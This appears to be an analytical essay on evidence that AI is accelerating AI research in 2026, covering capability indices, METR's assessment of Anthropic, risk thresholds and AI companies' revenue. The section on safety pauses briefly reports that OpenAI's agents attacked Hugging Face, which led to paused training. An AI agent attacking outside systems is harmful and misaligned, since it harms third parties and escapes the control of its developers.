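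Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines benchmark results into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the units are arbitrary. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by roughly 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5 and 13 months after it, which is a rate of about 16 points a year. The public index was therefore still close to its post-2024 trend.

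In the spring, Mythos Preview looked like a possible break from the trend. Outside estimates put it roughly on trend on the ECI, but it was well ahead of trend on Anthropic's own version of the index. Todd thought the most likely explanations were that Anthropic had been catching up with its competitors or had trained an unusually large model, though he could not rule out a feedback loop.

A straight line on the ECI can correspond to exponential growth in time horizons. Naam reports a rule of thumb that the 80 per cent time horizon doubles with every five-point rise in the ECI. On that rule, a rise of 15 points a year would mean three doublings, so the time horizon would grow eightfold every year.

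*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure can settle which picture is right. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but a point on a capability measure need not represent the same improvement everywhere. A small rise in a benchmark score might reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Stretching one part of the scale could turn a straight line into a curve without changing the order of the models.

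The trend line also doesn't show what causes the trend, and AI's help may be offsetting the growing difficulty of research. A bend in the line is better evidence of a real change when measures built in different ways bend at about the same time, as the ECI and time horizons did around 2024. Even then, the cause could be extra compute or a new training method.

### Tests of AI research itself

Some benchmarks test the skills that the feedback loop depends on. METR's suite includes five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems. In one, an agent has to repair a damaged part of a language model, and in another it uses small training runs to find the best settings for a larger one. Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5 and did far better on four of the five tasks.

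| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5's success rate | Opus 4.6's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model with reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Getting a model to solve programming problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predicting the best settings for a larger training run | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a damaged model | 50% | 100% |

These tasks leave little room for later models to improve. They are also optimisation tasks with an easily checked score, a kind of task current AI does well. Anthropic has its own tests of this kind, including one in which a model has to speed up code for training a small language model. METR notes that Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at such work.

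Agents do worse when people have already found most of the easy improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up NanoGPT training code, which volunteers had already sped up from about 45 minutes to under 2. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made the code about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster. AI was the better value only up to a budget of between zero and $3,300, depending on the model. The project's maintainer thought about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though many were not very original. The models improved within about a year, but their gains are far from what an intelligence explosion would need.

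Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on something closer to real research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result.

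Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and the human authors may have favoured their own approach. But the study tested whether experts find an agent's paper convincing, which RE-Bench does not. An agent can fail this test even if its code works and it runs every experiment it planned.

METR found a similar weakness in its next round of tests, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they were still improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers.

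### Easily checked tasks and messier work

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can tell whether an answer is right. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures that mostly test programming and mathematics, where companies have deliberately tried to improve. It did not find this acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve without external tools. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models arrived, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

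The most dramatic reported advance is in mathematics. In November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and a human collaborator had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the field's most famous open problems. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Even if the claim holds up, proving an existing conjecture does not resolve Ord's doubt about whether AI can ask powerful questions.

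METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found exponential trends similar to software's in other areas, such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen. The time horizons were very different, though, and much of the data was weaker than for software. METR has also found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when the work only has to pass an automatic test.

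OpenAI's internal data provide a better comparison, because they concern actual research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could manage at that level of success had roughly doubled or more in seven months.

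Those success rates are still low compared with benchmark results. Naam calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools) and about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons projected from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR's human testers were unfamiliar with the projects, and Naam cites an estimate that this could account for a gap of up to tenfold. Even the full tenfold would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

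Naam adds that the gap at an 80 per cent success rate is growing. The OpenAI figures at lower success rates are harder to reconcile with the idea that agents are not improving at real work. They fit better with agents that can do many more long tasks than before but still fail too often on short ones.

How easily a task can be checked also doesn't fully explain how well AI does at it. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models, even though coding is usually considered a strength of AI. Working in a large, unfamiliar system with requirements that nobody has fully written down may be as much of an obstacle as the lack of an automatic test.

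### Unreleased models and pauses

Public charts usually plot a model at its release date, which may come months after its developer starts using the model. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by a steady 15 ECI points a year. If the delay before release shrinks from six months to two over a year, the public sees 16 months of progress in 12 months, a gain of 20 points. If the delay instead grows by four months, the public sees a gain of only 10 points, even though the company's internal progress is the same in both cases.

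Zvi Mowshowitz notes that at Anthropic, adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. METR's public series also has gaps, because METR has limited staff and does not test every important model. In early September, it still had not published time horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

Safety pauses distorted the 2026 trend further. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused other training and testing of its most capable models, and it later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A gap in releases during those months could look like a technical slowdown, and the next release could look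 like a sudden jump. Only pauses in training delay progress itself, since shelving a release just delays when the public sees it.

Scores for internal models would help to separate the two. OpenAI took a step in this direction in November by publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text after pretraining. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the later model was much more capable. It then improved greatly by GPT-6.2, and an unreleased model did even better. Ord worries that this pattern is a measurement artefact, and companies that divide text into tokens differently cannot easily compare their results. Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, which was the source of almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025.

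## How much AI speeds up research inside the companies

Even with a full set of scores for unreleased models, outsiders would not know how much of the improvement came from AI. They also could not infer it from how much AI helps one engineer, because a large gain for one person can add little to the company's overall progress.

Most of the evidence is about individuals, and much of it is people's impressions of their own work. The best evidence about a whole company comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic in 2026.

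### What people say about their own speed

IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*, an article in Japanese, describes a 2025 experiment in which METR compared programmers' impressions of AI's effect on their speed with measurements. METR recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for several years. Each of them listed real tasks they needed to do, from fixing bugs to adding features, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and ran it with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

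The programmers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. Afterwards they still believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told IBM that the study did not yet show why. Quentin Anthony, one of the programmers, compared a language model to a button that has a small chance of solving the whole problem at once. He thought people keep pressing it because that is more fun than the slow alternative.

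Those tools are far out of date, so the slowdown is a poor guide to 2026. The programmers' misjudgment is more relevant, because they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. If they meant that AI had cut their time by a fifth, they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

A year later, technical workers were reporting much larger gains. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI had tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR had expected speed to rise more than value. For example, a researcher who draws thirty charts in the time she once needed for ten has tripled her speed, but the extra charts add little value if her paper has room for only ten.

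METR asked respondents the same question about three dates. They put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. These answers were mostly consistent with one another, but consistent answers can still be wrong. The programmers in the trial expected a speed-up and then wrongly thought they had experienced one. METR gives some tentative reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains, including lower estimates from its own staff.

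The largest self-reported gains come from Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, staff who used its most capable internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into answering them and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

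An error as large as the one in the 2025 trial would reduce the 12-fold gain for individuals to 8-fold. Even if 12 is exactly right, the company's research may speed up much less. A rough calculation can assume that staff account for a third of research effort, as their estimated share of costs suggests. If extra labour can partly make up for a fixed amount of computing power (an elasticity of substitution of 1), research effort then rises about 2.3-fold. If it can't, and the other two thirds of the work go no faster, the weak-link formula gives only about 1.4-fold.

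Surveys can also be too reassuring. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report used one to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR reviewed the argument and found that the survey was poorly framed, had too few respondents and used questions that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

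### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as many lines per day to the company's shared code as in 2021 to 2024. It said that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. It also said that it does not reward people for how much code they write, which removes one obvious reason to inflate the figure.

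Coding is only part of research, so research output may have grown by less than the eightfold increase in code. In a note on METR's website, Kwa (2026) estimates the gain in research output. He assumes that each line is as good and as concise as a line written before 2025, and applies several standard economic models. All of them imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of an Anthropic researcher. Kwa presents this as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

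A simple model, which is not Kwa's own, illustrates how such an inference works. The model assumes that researchers divide their time between coding and other work to produce the most research, and that AI speeds up only the coding. The table shows how much each researcher's output has risen if the amount of code has risen eightfold, for different elasticities of substitution between code and the other work.

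| Share of time spent coding before AI | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
| One third | 1.9-fold | 2.0-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Half | 2.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.9-fold |

The elasticity hardly matters, which is surprising because economists usually argue about it more than anything else. In the middle row, researchers write eight times as much code. If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, they respond to faster coding mainly by spending less time on it, so they would write that much only if AI had made coding about 34 times as fast. If extra code is a good substitute, they shift their time towards coding, and making it four times as fast is enough. The two speed-ups are worth about the same because extra code is less valuable in the first case.

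The share of time that researchers used to spend coding matters much more. Narayanan estimates that share at about a third for software engineering, which gives a twofold speedup. An AI researcher who spends more of the week reading results and planning experiments would get a smaller speedup, perhaps 1.5-fold.

The quality of the code matters too. If AI needs two lines where a person would have needed one, the real increase is fourfold, and the values in the middle row fall to between 1.5 and 1.7. Kwa's conclusion is plausible, but it depends on an assumption about code quality that Anthropic itself seems to doubt. It is also about a researcher's output, not how much faster the company's models improve.

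### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

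METR had unusually good access. Zvi reproduces its summary of what Anthropic shared, which included:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with samples of the tasks
- training compute in many areas
- records of how algorithms and data efficiency had improved
- headcount, and which staff were responsible for which advances
- spending on AI agents over time
- internal documents about research contributions that AI had made autonomously.

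METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff and met often with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this kind of acceleration. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index has been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

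| What METR estimated | Rate of progress, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement for October 2026 | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

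A 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. When METR varied the method (second row), the lowest estimate was 1.1, which would be barely any acceleration. The case for a doubling therefore depends partly on METR's judgement about which analysis is best, and partly on evidence other than the index.

The estimate also depends on models that nobody outside the company can test. Three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Adding unreleased models raised the estimate from Anthropic's earlier figure of 1.7 times to 1.9 times, so new models could raise or lower it further.

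METR's staff initially thought that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research gets harder and depends on growth in compute, so other inputs would have to increase remarkably fast to make up for both. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi. After seeing the private data, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment came to believe that progress had roughly doubled in speed, though some disagreement remained. Their conclusion is more credible because they had not expected it.

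### The baseline problem

METR compares Anthropic's current progress with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. If progress was unusually slow in that period, an ordinary rate now would look like an acceleration. METR acknowledges reasons to think Anthropic's early growth was unusually low.

When other companies' models are included, the estimated acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times. Raising Anthropic's earlier rate by about 36 per cent would have the same effect. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considers two explanations for the difference. The earlier figures may understate how good Anthropic's models were, which would make the later rise look too steep, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

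Under the first explanation, the true acceleration at Anthropic is probably below 1.9. Under the second, the other companies' scores are a less reliable guide, and 1.9 may be about right. Another possibility is Naam's view that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors, which a company can do by adopting methods that others already use. This would be real progress, but the faster pace would not last once Anthropic caught up.

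METR also limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". The news article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* explains that these are tasks that a computer program or language model can grade. Progress on messier work might have sped up less. On the other hand, METR thinks that growth in AECI has sometimes understated the growth in models' practical effects. It also saw evidence that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, which an average over a year would partly hide.

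### How much of the acceleration came from AI

Anthropic's training compute was growing throughout, so the earlier rate of progress already includes the effect of that growth. Compute can explain an acceleration only if its growth sped up. The slope that Cunningham and colleagues estimate for the Epoch index implies that tripling training compute every year adds about 7 points a year. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, and that AECI responds to compute in the same way. Compute would have to grow about twelvefold a year, instead of threefold, to account for the extra 9 points by itself.

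METR had the company's compute figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though spending on staff, data or experiments could have contributed. It says causes other than AI probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025.

METR guesses that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If progress has doubled in speed and other causes supplied a fifth of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as it used to be. AI would then have raised the speed from 1.2 to 2 times the old rate, making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Lifland and colleagues used the same figure in their forecasts.

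METR calls the 80 per cent substantially uncertain, and it is the weakest step between the assessment and the argument for an intelligence explosion. The index cannot show why models improved faster, so METR relied on interviews, surveys, usage data and ruling out other causes. METR says the interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace. But they are probably also consistent with a smaller effect, because individual gains are only loosely connected to a company's overall speed.

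### Assistance, autonomy and bottlenecks

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet, by itself, make the most important contributions to training a model (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full statement). If METR is right, most of the acceleration came while people were still making the main decisions.

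METR also looked for obstacles that might stop further progress over the next 12 months and found no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data. But its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current one. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's current view.

METR's finding is better evidence about 2027 than about whether software alone could sustain an intelligence explosion. It appears to count against Erdil and Barnett's argument about a shortage of compute for experiments, but METR was assessing a company that keeps buying chips. Such a company could go a year without a shortage and still face one later, once AI was doing most of the thinking.

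METR concludes that there is a significant risk of further acceleration, because AI will take over more research tasks and there is no obvious bottleneck. It warns that it may have missed an important one.

### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on what was missing. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could help other AI developers speed up.

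METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence also has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic are unsure how to combine it. Access to the full version would help outside experts check the reasoning, but they might still not agree.

McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up the company's research, though it is hard to determine by how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR.

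His argument is reasonable, but it leaves readers without the evidence on what caused the acceleration, the question they most disagree about. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in how the findings looked, because it was preparing for an IPO later in November that could be the largest ever. METR is funded by donations, and McCandlish says it had complete independence. Zvi repeats the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should read the full version.

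### How much of the work AI leads

Anthropic also measures automation directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" is a level on Anthropic's automation scale at which Claude is in charge of the work but people still supervise it.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which let it classify far more work than people could have read. However, a model might overrate work by models like itself. If Anthropic also changes the model that does the rating, part of any rise could come from that change. Human raters could check for both problems by classifying a random sample without knowing the model's ratings.

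Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi, extended the trend and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The forecast holds only if the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first quarter was. But companies usually hand over the easiest work first, and the hardest part of AI research may be deciding what is worth doing.

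The weak-link formula helps connect the index with METR's estimate. Suppose the index measures shares of research time, and the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads takes no time at all. If the rest went no faster than before, research as a whole would be only about 1.35 times as fast. So if AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, much of the effect must come from helping with work that people still lead, which agrees with what Anthropic's staff told METR.

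OpenAI made a comparable claim in September, saying that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

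Naam, writing in September, saw little progress in OpenAI's chart of agents' results on real research tasks. OpenAI's later estimates are stronger evidence of progress, since the success rate on tasks of two to eight hours at least doubled between March and October. But a task counts as a success even if a person had to step in. In those cases the agent is assisting the person, and the value of its help depends on how long that person spends on the task. If an agent does work that would take a researcher six hours and she corrects it in one, she saves five hours. If she needs five hours to find the mistake, she saves only one.

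OpenAI has not published an estimate like METR's of how much faster its models improve because of AI. The closest figure is the 1.6-fold rise in its experiments per researcher. This is in the same range as the effect METR attributes to AI at Anthropic, but the similarity may be a coincidence.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

One part of the AI research threshold in Anthropic's safety policy requires progress to double in speed, largely because of automation. The company assessed itself against this threshold in its August 2026 Risk Report, which covered February to July. It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before, because models were reaching the top scores on its best tests (ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026)).

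The public version of the Risk Report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which expressed more uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

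METR's criticism is fair. Its interval for the acceleration in AECI runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A reader of the public version would have concluded that Anthropic was safely below its threshold, when the company was unsure.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed what METR calls Anthropic's early warning threshold. It published this verdict in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the same day as the larger assessment.

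Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, went further. Based on her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy, it appears to her that the company has crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's central numbers do not quite support this under a strict reading of the policy, which requires progress to be twice as fast as it would be without significant contributions from AI. By those numbers, AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If other causes account for a fifth of the increase, progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as in 2024 and 2025 for AI alone to have doubled it.

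Several points support Cotra's reading. METR would not be surprised by a threefold acceleration, which would be enough. AI was already giving some help by late 2025, so the earlier rate includes some of its effect, and the true effect may be larger than 1.7. Because the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects, the company could meet the condition before the index shows a clear doubling.

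The estimate for all developers suggests that Anthropic has not met the condition. An acceleration of only 1.4 times would fall short even if AI caused all of it. METR also describes further acceleration as a significant risk, which is weaker than the policy's requirement that it be likely.

McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands in relation to the policy. To resolve the disagreement, Anthropic would have to state which baseline it uses and how fast it thinks its models would have improved without help from AI.

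## What deployment and economic data show

Anthropic kept most of the evidence about its research speed private, but it had to publish its accounts to sell shares to the public in November 2026. These accounts are the best evidence so far of what customers pay for advanced AI. Sales have grown extremely fast from almost nothing but are still tiny compared with the world economy. Surveys and official statistics show much less change outside the AI companies, and economists disagree about whether a transformation would show up in them yet.

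### What customers pay

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that it reached $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) gives revenue of $4.73 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and about $11.6 billion for the second, an increase of about 145 per cent. Growth slowed to 47 per cent in the third quarter. Quarterly figures in a prospectus are normally unaudited.

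The same filing shows a net loss of $104 billion over nine months, but most of it is an accounting charge, recorded because Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares and the shares became far more valuable. The operating loss, a better measure of the business, was $567 million in the third quarter, or about 3 per cent of revenue.

OpenAI is still private, so most of its figures come from unnamed sources. One told Bloomberg that third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50 per cent more than in the second quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) repeats another unnamed source's figure of $10.9 billion for the operating loss. If both figures are right, revenue covered less than half of OpenAI's operating costs.

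Companies also quote annualised revenue, or run rate, which projects recent sales over a whole year. Anthropic's was $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. Unnamed people quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) put OpenAI's at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal outlook.

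| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion (company filing) | $10 billion (unnamed source) |
| Operating loss, July to September 2026 | $0.57 billion (company filing) | $10.9 billion (unnamed source) |
| Annualised revenue | $81 billion on 31 October (company's own measure) | $50 billion on 30 November (unnamed sources) |

Figures from anonymous sources can be badly wrong. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion a year. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, later said on the record that it was close to $50 billion at the end of that month. Her figure fits the quarterly revenue of $10 billion better. That amounts to $40 billion a year, and if sales were growing by half every quarter, the annual rate at the end of the quarter would have been about $49 billion.

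Anthropic and OpenAI have also counted revenue differently in the past, so their combined run rate of about $131 billion is only a rough total. Some of the money comes from within the AI industry. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint thinks these customers probably include rival laboratories training models on Claude's answers.

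### What the data centres cost

Spending on data centres is several times larger. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77 per cent on the year before, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. These totals are planned rather than audited spending, and they cover all capital investment, including some warehouses and offices.

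AI companies have promised to pay for much of this capacity. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases come to $895.4 billion, almost all of it for computing, and about half falls due by 2030. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Adding these sums to the cloud companies' plans would count many of the same data centres twice, once when Microsoft or Google builds them and again when an AI company rents them.

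Anthropic's commitments are about 11 times its annualised revenue. It can meet them only if sales keep growing or investors keep funding it. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that the company expected about $104.8 billion after fees from its share sale and a private placement, more than three times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. Google and Nvidia each put in $10 billion, and AMD, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought smaller stakes.

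Several of these investors sell chips or cloud services to Anthropic. Nvidia could pay $10 billion for shares and get much of it back in chip orders, even if no one outside the industry had bought more AI. So the investment shows that well-informed companies expect strong demand, but it is weaker evidence that the demand already exists.

### When AI revenue would become large

World output was $118 trillion in 2025, so a combined $131 billion is about 0.11 per cent of it. If revenue keeps multiplying by the same factor every year, the time it takes to reach a chosen target is

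years = ln(target ÷ current revenue) ÷ ln(annual growth factor)

One per cent of world output is $1.18 trillion, nine times current revenue. Revenue that triples every year would reach that level in two years. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled annually in recent years. The last column uses a slower rate, chosen for illustration.

| Share of world output | Revenue needed | If revenue triples each year | If revenue grows by half each year |
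|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.18 trillion | 2.0 years | 5.4 years |
| 10% | $11.8 trillion | 4.1 years | 11.1 years |

The table holds world output constant. If output grew by 5 per cent a year in money terms, the longest time would rise from 11.1 to 12.6 years.

These dates depend heavily on the growth rate, which changes quickly, so it would be a mistake to read them as forecasts. Anthropic's revenue would grow about 36-fold in a year at its second-quarter rate, but less than fivefold at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI's annualised revenue has not grown recently, according to the figures above.

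Revenue also overstates what an AI company adds to output. GDP is a sum of value added, which is what a firm sells minus what it buys from other firms. If an AI company charges an insurer $100 and pays $60 to a cloud provider, its own value added is $40. If the insurer pays by dropping a contractor who charged $100 for the same work, total output rises only once the contractor finds other work. But revenue can greatly understate AI's benefits, since customers may gain much more than they pay.

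### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys a large rotating sample of American businesses every two weeks. It used to ask whether a firm had used AI to produce goods or services, and about a tenth said yes. In late 2025 it began asking about use in any business function, including marketing and bookkeeping, and the share jumped to more than a sixth. The new wording caused the jump, so joining the two series would show a false burst of adoption.

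The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of firms using AI, as measured by the survey's new question, had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that pace, half of all firms would be using AI in a little under five years. The survey doesn't measure how much of a firm's work involves AI, so a dentist who drafts letters with a chatbot counts as much as an insurer that handles all its claims with AI.

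Large companies have gone further. McKinsey found in August 2026 that 40 per cent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of respondents who saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

Anthropic's customer figures also suggest wide but shallow use. Over the year to September, more than half of the Fortune 500 each paid it at least $100,000, and the number of customers paying that much rose from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900. For a company with $10 billion in sales, $100,000 is 0.001% of revenue. Many of these customers surely pay much more, but reaching the threshold shows only that someone in the company has a sizeable account.

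*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, reports a survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues summarise. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. Because output would rise by less than productivity, these forecasts imply a fall in employment of about 0.6 per cent.

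A gain of 1.4 per cent over three years is a little under half a percentage point a year. Added to America's usual productivity growth of about 1.9 per cent a year, that would be welcome but far from an economic transformation. Executives may be poor forecasters, but they are better placed to notice whether their own firm has changed, and most had noticed no change. However, most of the three years they looked back on came before AI agents worked well.

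### More code, but not as much more software

AI should have affected programming first. Developers adopted AI early, the models are good at programming, and coding tools have driven much of Anthropic's growth. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, compared changes at several stages of software production. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise correspondingly.

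Weak links would produce this result, since writing code faster does not lead more people to use it. It is also possible that the value will come later, or that it lies in private software. A bank that uses AI to replace an old payments system may save a lot of money without publishing anything.

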